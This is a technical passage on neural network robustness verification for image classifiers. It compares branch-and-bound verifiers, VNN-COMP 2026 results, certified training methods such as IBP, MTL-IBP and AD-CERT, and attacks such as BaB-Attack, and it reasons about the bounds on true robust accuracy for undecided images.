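| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 1.0% | 43.4% | 71.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 76.5% | 2 | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 35.5% | 39.6% | 45.5% | 48.5% | 49.0% | 50.0% | 2 | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5% | 40.0% | 46.5% | 48.0% | 48.5% | 49.5% | 2 | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 23.5% | 39.6% | 42.5% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 53.0% | 9 | 85% |
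| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.0% | 47.8% | 51.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.5% | 3 | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 21.5% | 32.8% | 47.5% | 49.0% | 54.5% | 65.0% | 21 | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 43.5% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 58.5% | 62.0% | 63.5% | 3 | 93% |

Across the seven networks, PGD found no adversarial example for 421 images that CROWN could not certify. Branching with β-CROWN certified 311 of these, and BICCOS certified another 68 using cuts and shared trees. CROWN's bounds were therefore too loose on at least 379 of the 421 images, or 90%. At most 42 can have an adversarial example that PGD missed.

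Comparisons between SDP-FO and the other columns are less exact. The SDP-FO figures are not multiples of half a point, so they cannot be shares of 200 images, but all of them would fit a sample of 500. BICCOS closed between 66% and 97% of the gap left by SDP-FO, though a few points of that may come from the different samples.

Branch and bound closes the gap completely on the MNIST network. The default version of BICCOS certified 75.5% of the images, but two simpler versions certified 76.5%, which equals the PGD bound. Assuming the verifier's rounding errors did not affect any proof, the true robust accuracy on these 200 images is 76.5%, PGD succeeded on every vulnerable image, and CROWN's figure of 1.0% was 75.5 points too low. The default version chooses its techniques automatically, and the extra ones it used here left less time for branching.

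Two networks still have wide gaps between certified and attacked accuracy. On the 200 images, the true robust accuracy lies between 54.5% and 65.0% for CNN-B-Adv and between 48.5% and 53.0% for CNN-A-Mix. CNN-B-Adv has 21 undecided images, half of the total across all networks. These two also had the widest gaps under CROWN among the CIFAR-10 networks. On CNN-B-Adv, GCP-CROWN certified only three more images than β-CROWN, and BICCOS certified another 11. Without cuts from a MILP solver and without the extra trees, BICCOS reached 52.0%, so most of the gain came from the cuts it derived from solved cases.

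Differences of one or two images mean little. Using the same limit, Zhang and colleagues published GCP-CROWN results of 72.0% on the MNIST network and 48.5% on CNN-B-Adv, against 70.5% and 49.0% in the reruns. The original β-CROWN figures from 2021 are up to 2 points lower than the reruns, probably because the reruns used newer hardware and code. With 200 images, the standard error is about 3.5 points for an accuracy near 50%, so the table's figures are much less precise for the full test sets than for these images.

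### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools give different answers, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

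α,β-CROWN, the program that contains β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, won in 2024 for the fourth year in a row, according to Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. Eight teams took part in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. In 2026 there were eleven teams with 13 tools, and α,β-CROWN came first again, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The runner-up, Vibecheck, also uses branch and bound on graphics processors. Its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. PyRAT, which splits on ReLUs for larger networks, came third. NeuralSAT, whose search borrows from logic solvers that learn from dead ends, came fourth.

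One entrant, SuperSimple, is a baseline that runs a PGD attack, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither approach settles the problem. It came ninth. The competition covers aircraft controllers, power systems and many other applications besides image classification, so a tool's ranking is weak evidence of how well it does on adversarially trained image networks.

The 2026 rules also address the rounding problem from the discussion of exact arithmetic. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could both count as correct. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the constraints exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not overturn another tool's proof.

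#### The largest networks

The largest networks with published counts for several of these methods are residual networks from the competition's benchmarks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes. Zhou and colleagues report that the networks in these benchmarks have 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, but Ladner and colleagues list 2.5 to 3.8 million. Each benchmark has 200 problems, with a time limit of about 100 seconds per problem in 2026.

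| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper bound | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 | 157 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 | 183 of 200 |

The "Decided" column adds the problems outside the upper bound to those that BICCOS certified, for a total of 79% of the CIFAR-100 problems and 92% of the TinyImageNet ones. Cuts from a MILP solver no longer help at this scale, and even BICCOS resolves only six of the 49 CIFAR-100 problems that β-CROWN leaves undecided. Benchmark proposers choose the problems, so these percentages may differ for ordinary test images.

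The 2026 competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems for it, too few to estimate how often the method succeeds on typical inputs. *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) tested a logistics-planning network with 105.8 million parameters. Its system, which combines quick attacks with bounds from the CROWN family, settled all ten problems in an average of 2.6 seconds each. Six of the ten had counterexamples. This suggests that bound propagation is feasible in memory and time on a network of that size, but ten problems from one application are weak evidence about robust accuracy.

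## How the training method changes the gap

Branch and bound narrows the gap by using more computation to verify a fixed network. Training can narrow it by producing a network that is easier to bound. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the same seven-layer network has a gap of about 72 percentage points after adversarial training and 0.1 points after training on interval bounds. However, the network trained on interval bounds is 21 points less accurate on unaltered images.

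### Why training on bounds makes units stable

Interval bound propagation (IBP) describes the range of each value by a centre and a radius. If a unit's inputs have radii rᵢ and weights wᵢ, the weighted sum has radius Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ. After the ReLU, an always-inactive unit outputs 0 throughout the box, so it adds no width to later layers. An always-active unit passes its radius on in full, and an unstable unit passes on part of it. Training on a loss computed from these bounds therefore favours small weights and always-inactive units.

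The loss in adversarial training depends only on the network's scores at the points PGD finds, so it doesn't penalize a unit for switching on and off elsewhere in the box. This fits the earlier counts for one MNIST architecture, which had more than four times as many unstable units after adversarial training as after certified training. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) also found that certified networks have fewer active units.

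Stability has a price, and the two-ReLU network shows what it is. Subtract a constant b, between 0 and 2, from both hidden inputs, so that the margin becomes

T − ReLU(z₁ − b) − ReLU(z₂ − b).

The true maximum of the two ReLUs' sum is 2 − b, but interval bounds let both reach 2 − b at once. At T = 2.5 this gives:

| b | Exact minimum margin | Interval bound | Looseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2 |
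| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Interval bounds certify the input once b is above 0.75. At b = 2 both units are inactive throughout the box, so the bound is exact and the margin is constant. The network is easy to verify there because it no longer responds to its input. If the network needed those two units to recognise images of the rival class, the change would reduce clean accuracy.

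### Training for stability directly

A training method can also penalise instability itself. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a term to the loss for each unit with intermediate bounds l and u:

−tanh(1 + u·l).

The product u·l is negative exactly when the unit is unstable. For an unstable unit with l = −1 and u = 3, the penalty is 0.96, close to its maximum of 1. It is almost −1 for two stable units, an always-active one with l = 1 and u = 3 and an always-inactive one with l = −3 and u = −1. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which can classify a stable unit as unstable but never the reverse, so the penalty applies to every unstable unit.

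Xiao and colleagues started from adversarial training on MNIST at ε = 0.1. They first made the weights sparser, because a MILP solver runs faster when its constraints contain fewer variables. They measured the effect with the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Mean seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970.43 |
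| Plus a penalty on the size of the weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 21.99 |
| Plus removal of small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.71 |
| Plus removal of some ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.43 |

The first row covers only 100 images, with an hour for each. The others cover the whole test set with two minutes per image, so the improvement is larger than it appears from the certified accuracies alone. Together, the three changes lower clean accuracy by 0.23 points.

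With the stability penalty, certified accuracy rose to 94.33% and the mean time fell to 0.49 seconds, 13 times faster than the last row. Across Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made verification 4 to 13 times faster, and they describe their MNIST networks' accuracy as still state of the art. On CIFAR-10 they certified 45.93% at 2/255 and only 20.27% at 8/255. Later methods certify far more at both radii by training on interval bounds.

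### One architecture, several training methods

Training on interval bounds alone costs a lot of clean accuracy, so newer methods mix the bound with an attack. The simplest mixture is MTL-IBP, whose loss *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) defines as

(1 − α) · (loss at an adversarial example) + α · (loss from interval bounds).

At α = 0 this is adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is pure IBP training. For values in between, the loss is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid, because the verifier checks the finished weights and its guarantees don't depend on how those weights were trained.

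SABR, another mixed method, computes interval bounds over a small box around an adversarial example instead of the full perturbation box. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which keeps the interval part of MTL-IBP and changes the attack part. AD-CERT first trains a "teacher" network adversarially, then trains a new network to give the same class probabilities on adversarial examples as the teacher gives on the unaltered images.

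The table compares four training methods on CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network that most papers on certified training use. Gaps are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Clean | Attacked | Certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial (PGD) | 99.47 | 98.97 | about 0 | about 99 |
| | IBP | 98.87 | 98.27 | 98.26 | 0.01 |
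| | MTL-IBP | 99.18 | 98.44 | 98.37 | 0.07 |
| | AD-CERT | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial (PGD) | 99.43 | 93.83 | about 0 | about 94 |
| | IBP | 98.54 | 94.30 | 93.80 | 0.50 |
| | MTL-IBP | 98.74 | 94.55 | 93.90 | 0.65 |
| | AD-CERT | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 | about 72 |
| | IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 0.11 |
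| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 3.28 |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 | about 36 |
| | IBP | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 | 0.20 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 | 0.61 |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 46.78 | 33.16 | about 0 | about 33 |
| | IBP | 26.77 | 19.84 | 19.82 | 0.02 |
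| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 | 28.49 | 27.73 | 0.76 |
| | AD-CERT | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 | 2.95 |

The AD-CERT rows come from Melis and colleagues, who used the verifier α,β-CROWN with up to 400 seconds of branch and bound and 1,000 seconds in total per image. The other rows come from Mao and colleagues, who used MN-BaB with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The attacked accuracies for adversarial training and AD-CERT were measured with AutoAttack. For the IBP and MTL-IBP networks, Mao and colleagues used PGD together with MN-BaB's own search for counterexamples, a combination they found slightly stronger than AutoAttack on networks of this kind.

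Mao and colleagues based "about 0" on only the first ten images for each adversarially trained network, none of which the verifier certified in time. If those ten are typical, the certified share could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The gap at 2/255 would then be at least 46 points, which is still 14 times the largest gap of any certified network in the table.

One 2026 experiment seems to show the opposite. Deshmukh and colleagues verified small CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.008 and report verification rates of 58% for adversarial training and 0% for IBP training. However, their count probably includes images that the network misclassifies consistently. They report 94% for the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.001, but they trained it at 8/255, where even CNN7 classifies only 78.71% of unaltered images correctly. They also trained the two networks at different radii and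 gave the interval loss at most half the weight.

#### The smallest gap is not the best result

The IBP network at 2/255 has a gap of 0.11 points, and AD-CERT has a gap of 3.31. AD-CERT leaves more images undecided but still certifies 9 points more, because its attacked accuracy is 12 points higher.

The weight α controls this trade-off. Melis and colleagues chose α = 0.5 for MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the gaps are under a point. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet, where the gaps are about 3 points, they chose 0.01 and 0.005 respectively. On TinyImageNet they also trained networks with eight values of α between 0.05 and 0.0005. Clean and attacked accuracy rose as α fell. Certified accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply because the networks became too hard to verify. The network with the highest certified accuracy was therefore somewhat harder to verify than those trained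 with larger α.

Neither group determined how many of its undecided images were missed attacks and how many were due to verifier looseness. The split matters little for the smallest gaps. On the IBP network at 8/255, the two causes together account for at most 20 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 331 on the AD-CERT network at 2/255.

### How a weaker verifier changes the ranking

Papers rank certified training methods by certified accuracy, so the ranking can change with the verifier. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retrained networks with four methods, using the published settings, and verified them with CROWN alone, which does no branching. The table compares their results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with the branch-and-bound results of Mao and colleagues. CROWN-IBP trains on bounds computed with CROWN for the final layer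 and intervals for the others.

| Training | Certified by CROWN | Attacked accuracy, same network | Certified by branch and bound, Mao and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.82% | 57.11% |
| IBP | 53.21% | 57.50% | 55.99% |
| MTL-IBP | 50.09% | 68.76% | 64.41% |
| SABR | 46.29% | 64.06% | 63.61% |

The two older methods rank first when CROWN is the verifier and last when branch and bound is. The two sets of networks come from different training runs, but the attacked accuracies rule that out as the main explanation for the change in ranking. No verifier could certify more than 57.82% of images for the CROWN-IBP network in the first two columns, whereas 18.67% of images are still undecided for MTL-IBP, and a stronger verifier might certify some of them.

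The published MTL-IBP network gives a cleaner comparison because the weights stay the same when the verifier changes. At 2/255, its certified accuracy was 51.35% without branching and 63.24% with it. At 8/255, branching added only 0.8 points, from 34.64% to 35.44%. Training relies far more on interval bounds at the larger radius, so branching has less looseness to remove.

A verifier can also do better on networks trained for it. Xiao and colleagues cite an early example involving a semidefinite verifier and Wong and Kolter's linear-programming verifier, in which each did much worse on networks trained for the other.

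Extra time matters less once a verifier uses branching. Kaulen and colleagues reduced the limit for α,β-CROWN from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, and the set of best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy stayed the same. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, total verification time dropped from 1,311 hours to 208. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds.

However, the result still depends on the verifier when a method leaves many images undecided. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST, which trains the new network to imitate the teacher's internal features instead of its output probabilities. Both methods used the same teacher, training pipeline and verifier.

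| Dataset and ε | Training | Attacked | Certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 68.38% | 65.20% | 3.18 |
| | CC-DIST | 69.97% | 59.80% | 10.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 30.68% | 27.68% | 3.00 |
| | CC-DIST | 32.66% | 23.57% | 9.09 |

AD-CERT has the higher certified accuracy and CC-DIST the higher attacked accuracy. CC-DIST has three times as many undecided images, so a perfect verifier could rank either method first. The published results for CC-DIST are much better than these, at 64.60% and 27.88%. Melis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the teacher and acknowledge that more tuning might narrow it.

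#### Tuning and noise

Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. Mao and colleagues' CROWN-IBP network at 2/255 has 67.60% clean and 57.11% certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues searched the training settings automatically and found a CROWN-IBP network with 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, their search raised MTL-IBP to 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy, and the latter is higher than AD-CERT's in the table above.

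At 8/255 the methods reach almost the same certified accuracy. IBP, the oldest of them, reaches 35.28%, and AD-CERT reaches 35.84%. Over three training runs with different random seeds, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and MTL-IBP averaged 35.05% with a standard deviation of 0.90 points. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as insignificant and conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

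Most of these figures also slightly overestimate performance on new images, because researchers commonly tune the training settings on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on held-out training images instead, the networks had worse trade-offs on CIFAR-10 at both radii.

### The gap between the records

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the highest attacked accuracy and the highest certified accuracy belong to very different networks.

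| Network | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, adversarial training | 93.6% | 75.28% | – |
| SortNet, a network without ReLUs | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |
| CNN7 with AD-CERT, the best ReLU network in Melis and colleagues' comparison | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The first row is the RobustBench leader in Bunzel's survey. SortNet gets its certificates from its design. If no input coordinate changes by more than ε, no class score does either, so an image is robust whenever its margin exceeds 2ε. The gap between the records is 34.89 points, or 39.44 if only ReLU networks count.

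The networks also differ in size. A WideResNet-94-16 has 94 layers. In the standard design, most of them are 16 times as wide as in the basic version, which gives about 365 million weights. CNN7 has about 17 million, based on the layer sizes that Kaulen and colleagues list. The training data may differ too. Melis and colleagues used only the CIFAR-10 training set, with random flips and crops, while RobustBench also accepts networks trained on additional data.

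Adversarially trained versions of CNN7 make it possible to divide the 39.44 points. The best one Melis and colleagues report has an attacked accuracy of 42.55%.

| Step | From | To | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading network to CNN7, both with adversarial training | 75.28% attacked | 42.55% attacked | 32.73 |
| CNN7 with adversarial training to CNN7 with AD-CERT | 42.55% attacked | 36.69% attacked | 5.86 |
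| CNN7 with AD-CERT, attacked to certified | 36.69% attacked | 35.84% certified | 0.85 |

Most of the gap between the records therefore appears before the comparison reaches certified training. The 32.73 points combine the effects of size, data and training recipe, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes. The first two steps compare attacked accuracies, so the differences in true robust accuracy could be larger or smaller.

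A perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 points to the certified accuracy of CNN7 with AD-CERT, because AutoAttack has already found adversarial examples for all the other images that the network classifies correctly. On the WideResNet, it would replace the attacked accuracy of 75.28% with the exact robust accuracy, which could be any value up to that. If the exact value were 70%, the certified record would rise from 40.39% to 70% and belong to a network that never had certified training. The remaining gap between the attacked and certified records would consist entirely of images whose adversarial examples the attacks had missed.

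### Is robustness itself costly?

People sometimes infer from the low scores of certified networks that robustness and accuracy conflict. CNN7 provides a test because the architecture stays the same. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is:

| Training | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27% | 91.27% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67% | 78.71% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 54.28% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 2.60 points at the smaller radius and 12.56 at the larger one. This supports the view that robustness reduces clean accuracy, since these networks were not trained to be easy to verify and the loss grows with ε. Bunzel's survey also supports this view. He matched 96 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and the robust models had 7.59 points less clean accuracy on average. For the weaker ℓ2 perturbations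 of radius 0.5, the average loss was 3.50 points.

MTL-IBP loses another 9.85 points at 2/255 and 24.43 at 8/255. The evidence suggests that this loss comes instead from making the network provable with bounds that are quick to compute. At 2/255, MTL-IBP beats pure IBP training by 11 points of clean accuracy and 8 points of certified accuracy, and tuning improved CROWN-IBP on both measures too. If robustness had made the older networks' losses unavoidable, no method could have improved both measures at once on the same architecture. Theory does not require such a large loss either, since networks with almost exact interval bounds exist for any continuous function, as Baader and colleagues note.

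The MNIST results do not fit a general conflict either. At ε = 0.3, every certified network in the comparison has a higher attacked accuracy than the PGD-trained one, with clean accuracy less than a point lower. EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training, has an even higher attacked accuracy of 95.02%.

The second explanation depends on adversarially trained networks being about as robust as attacks suggest. At 2/255, AD-CERT's CNN7 is provably robust on 65.08% of images, and the PGD-trained CNN7 classifies 72.41% correctly under AutoAttack. The PGD-trained network's true robust accuracy is below AD-CERT's certified accuracy only if AutoAttack missed adversarial examples on more than 7.33% of the test images. On the seven benchmark networks from the branch-and-bound comparison, PGD missed them on at most 3% of images. Six of those networks were also tested at 2/255, but all seven are easier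 to verify than CNN7, so the comparison suggests that the PGD-trained CNN7 is more robust but does not prove it. At 8/255, the best adversarially trained CNN7 has 42.55% accuracy under attack and AD-CERT certifies 35.84%, a margin of 6.71 points, but the benchmark has no CIFAR-10 network at that radius for comparison.

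## What can be inferred about undecided inputs

The seven-layer CIFAR-10 network is probably more robust after adversarial training than after certified training, but a proof would have to settle thousands of images that AutoAttack has not broken and no verifier has certified. There is a reasonable argument that most such images are robust if the network had ordinary adversarial training:

1. Strong attacks agree closely even when they search in different ways. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the best single attack came within 24 images of AutoAttack's four attacks combined.
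2. Better verifiers keep certifying more images on the same weights. On the seven SDP-FO networks, they certified 379 of the 421 images that PGD had not broken and CROWN had not certified.
3. On networks that a complete verifier has solved, attacks had missed few images. On the adversarially trained MNIST network with 400 hidden units, 567 of the 638 undecided images turned out to be robust.

These observations are sound, but it's less clear what they imply about the images that are still undecided.

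### Attacks can agree and miss the same images

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, looked for adversarial examples that all the usual attacks miss. For each of eight networks, they ran AutoAttack and two strong versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 random restarts, on the 10,000 test images. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the surviving images. Only one image remained undecided across the two networks with certified training, compared with 3,200 across the other six.

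Six further attacks, including much longer runs of FAB and Square Attack and a setting of AutoAttack that takes more compute, together broke at most 11 of these 3,200 images. A new method, BaB-Attack, broke 88, even though the failure of the other six would normally count as strong evidence that nearly all the remaining images were robust.

BaB-Attack searches over the on/off patterns of the ReLUs, while the other attacks move the image around the box. For a fixed pattern the network is linear, so a linear program finds the smallest margin without following a gradient. In the two-ReLU network at T = 1.9, for example, PGD gets stuck in the left triangle, where both units are inactive and the margin is 1.9 everywhere. If BaB-Attack keeps unit 2 inactive but lets unit 1 take either state, the smallest margin is −0.1, at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, so that corner is an adversarial example.

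Real networks have far too many patterns to try them all, so BaB-Attack runs two searches in parallel:

- The top-down search splits on eight ReLUs at a time, which gives 256 cases for each starting case. It bounds them with α,β-CROWN, drops those with positive bounds and continues with a random selection that favours the most negative bounds. It passes the most promising cases to a MILP solver.
- The bottom-up search starts from images that PGD almost managed to turn into adversarial examples. It fixes the ReLUs on which these near misses agree, frees the others and lets a MILP solver find the smallest margin.

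On the harder MNIST network, BaB-Attack broke 32 images with the bottom-up search and 10 without it. Running PGD again from the same near misses did not help, because earlier attacks had already optimised them.

In the table, the certified and undecided columns count images out of 10,000. The last column gives the interval for true robust accuracy after BaB-Attack.

| Network | ε | Certified | Undecided | Broken by six more attacks | Broken by BaB-Attack | Interval |
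|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 8,171 | 47 | at most 6 | 20 (43%) | 81.71–81.98% |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 6,746 | 616 | at most 4 | 32 (5%) | 67.46–73.30% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 4,748 | 151 | 0 | 3 (2%) | 47.48–48.96% |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 4,965 | 265 | 0 | 1 (0.4%) | 49.65–52.29% |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 4,435 | 914 | 0 | 6 (0.7%) | 44.35–53.43% |
| CIFAR-10 F, normal training | 2/255 | 900 | 1,207 | 1 | 26 (2%) | 9.00–20.81% |

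Attacks that search the input box therefore miss some of the same vulnerable images. These images are a small share of the whole test set, since BaB-Attack lowered the upper bound by at most 0.32 points, but they can be a large share of the undecided group, as on MNIST A. The other 3,112 images may still be vulnerable, because BaB-Attack had at most an hour for each and does not search every pattern.

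Verifiers can also help an attack in a way that takes much less computation. A relaxed bound reaches its minimum at some point in the box, and the verifier can run the network there. The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* looks for counterexamples this way. For the two-ReLU network at T = 1.9, the relaxed margin is −0.1 − x₁, which is smallest at x₁ = 1. The real margin there is −0.1, so one extra run finds an adversarial example. At T = 2.5, the real margin at the same point is 0.5, so the image stays undecided.

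### Certified images are not a sample of the undecided ones

Later verifiers certified 90% of the images that CROWN had left undecided on the SDP-FO networks, but we can't infer that 90% of the remaining images are robust. A sound verifier removes only robust images from the undecided group, so the vulnerable share of the group grows with every improvement. If a share v of the group is vulnerable and a better verifier certifies a share c of it, the vulnerable share of what remains is

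v / (1 − c).

With v = 5% and c = 90%, half of the remaining images are vulnerable. MNIST A fits this pattern, since the verifier had settled nearly every image it could and at least 20 of the last 47 were vulnerable. Attacks instead lower the vulnerable share of the undecided group because they remove only vulnerable images, so the group's make-up depends on how much effort went into attacks and how much into verification.

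The share of undecided inputs that stronger verifiers certify has varied widely. On the SDP-FO networks, β-CROWN certified 74% of the images CROWN had left undecided, and BICCOS, the cutting-plane method of Zhou and colleagues, certified 62% of what β-CROWN left. On the competition's CIFAR-100 networks, BICCOS certified 12% of the problems β-CROWN left undecided. The remaining images may be harder to prove robust, or more of them may be vulnerable.

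Images that time out are also harder than the rest. A relaxation whose bound is 0.5 too low can still certify an image with a true minimum margin of 0.6, but if the margin is 0.1, branch and bound has to split further. If the minimum margin is barely negative, the adversarial region may be tiny and hard for an attack to find. Images that neither method can decide therefore probably have minimum margins close to zero, on either side. The robust share among easier images is weak evidence about the share in this group.

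Some verifiers also affect which inputs end up undecided by stopping early. In *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), the time limit is 1,800 seconds, but the verifier stops sooner if a problem looks likely to time out, so an image can be undecided because of a predicted timeout rather than an actual one.

The networks that have been solved exactly are also a selected group. The adversarially trained one in the argument above had 400 hidden units, and the larger ones that verifiers nearly finished used certified training. Marro and Lombardi's comparison with exact distances covered networks of up to 80,000 parameters and left out the images their solver could not finish. The six networks in the table have at most about 6,200 hidden units. Nobody can yet check exactly whether attacks miss a similar share on networks thousands of times larger.

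### The argument that undecided images are vulnerable

One argument that the networks are vulnerable is that many published defences lost tens of points of accuracy under stronger attacks. Another is that PGD fails most often when the nearest adversarial example lies just inside the radius, and undecided images are likely to include many such cases.

The record of broken defences is relevant mainly to networks with masked gradients or networks trained against attacks that were too weak, and much less to ordinary adversarial training. None of the ten CIFAR-10 networks with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack fell more than 4.58 points below its published robust accuracy.

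Adversarial examples near the radius matter most at large radii, especially on networks with certified training. PGD missed 43% of the vulnerable images on one such MNIST network at ε = 0.4. Adversarial examples that attacks missed also accounted for most of the small gap Salman and colleagues found at ε = 0.3. Adversarially trained MNIST networks show some of this effect too. BaB-Attack broke 52 of 663 undecided images (8%) on MNIST A and B, but only 10 of 1,330 (0.8%) on the three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks.

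For small CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary adversarial training at a radius of 2/255, the evidence suggests that most undecided images are robust. However, part of that evidence is that attacks failed, and BaB-Attack may be weaker on these networks than on MNIST networks.

### What each result proves

A new adversarial example lowers the upper bound on true robust accuracy by one image, and a new certificate raises the lower bound by one image. A timeout changes neither bound. The algorithm of Maleki and colleagues nevertheless classifies an image as non-robust when every verifier fails, although their definitions allow such an image to be robust.

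The following invented example uses 1,000 test images, of which the network classifies 850 correctly.

| Step | Certified | Broken | Undecided | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks break 330 images | 0 | 330 | 520 | 0–52.0% |
| A fast incomplete verifier certifies 300 | 300 | 330 | 220 | 30.0–52.0% |
| Branch and bound certifies 150 and finds 3 adversarial examples | 450 | 333 | 67 | 45.0–51.7% |
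| A verifier-guided attack finds 4 more | 450 | 337 | 63 | 45.0–51.3% |

True robust accuracy on these 1,000 images is between 45.0% and 51.3%, because 63 images are undecided. Along with this range, readers need the radius and norm, the attacks and their settings, the verifier, its time limit and any rule for stopping early.

The images already settled are a poor basis for estimating how many of the 63 undecided images are robust. Branch and bound settled 153 images, and 98% of them were robust. At that rate, only one or two of the 67 left over would be vulnerable, but the next attack found four, leaving 63.

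Dropping the undecided images from the test set has the same flaw. It gives 450 out of 937, or 48.0%, which is neither an upper nor a lower bound on robust accuracy. The figure is correct only if the undecided images are robust as often as the decided ones, which include the misclassified images.

If the 1,000 images are a random sample, sampling error adds a 95% margin of about 3 points at each end, so the interval for the wider population is roughly 42% to 54%. Testing more images would shrink those margins, but the 6.3-point gap between the bounds would remain unless a verifier or an attack settled more of the images.

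### Saving time and combining verifiers

The order of the steps affects the running time. In the example, the attacks and the fast verifier leave 220 images for branch and bound. With a limit of 200 seconds per image, that step takes at most about 12 hours, compared with up to 56 hours if it ran on all 1,000 images.

Deshmukh and colleagues call this approach attack-guided verification. On 512 MNIST images at ε = 0.1, quick gradient attacks broke 40% of the images, and the average time per image fell from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds. Skipping verification for those images would only have reduced the average to about 0.73 seconds, so something else must have contributed. The certification rates are also hard to trust. For one MNIST network, the rate rises from 18% at ε = 0.01 to 78% at ε = 0.08, even though a certificate for a larger box also covers the smaller one. In any case, the method saves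 time on images that a standard attack would have broken anyway, so it doesn't help with those that remain undecided.

A cascade runs several incomplete verifiers from fastest to slowest and stops when one certifies the image, so it certifies every image that at least one of them can certify. Maleki and colleagues tested a cascade of a linear-programming verifier (LP) and a semidefinite one (SDP) on an MNIST network with 500 hidden units. The upper bounds below are 100% minus their success rates for PGD. The last two columns compare the semidefinite verifier alone with the fastest version of the cascade, which leaves out constraints that barely tighten the bound.

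| ε | LP alone | SDP alone | Cascade | Upper bound | Minutes per image, SDP | Minutes per image, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 90% | 329 | 111 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 318 | 146 |
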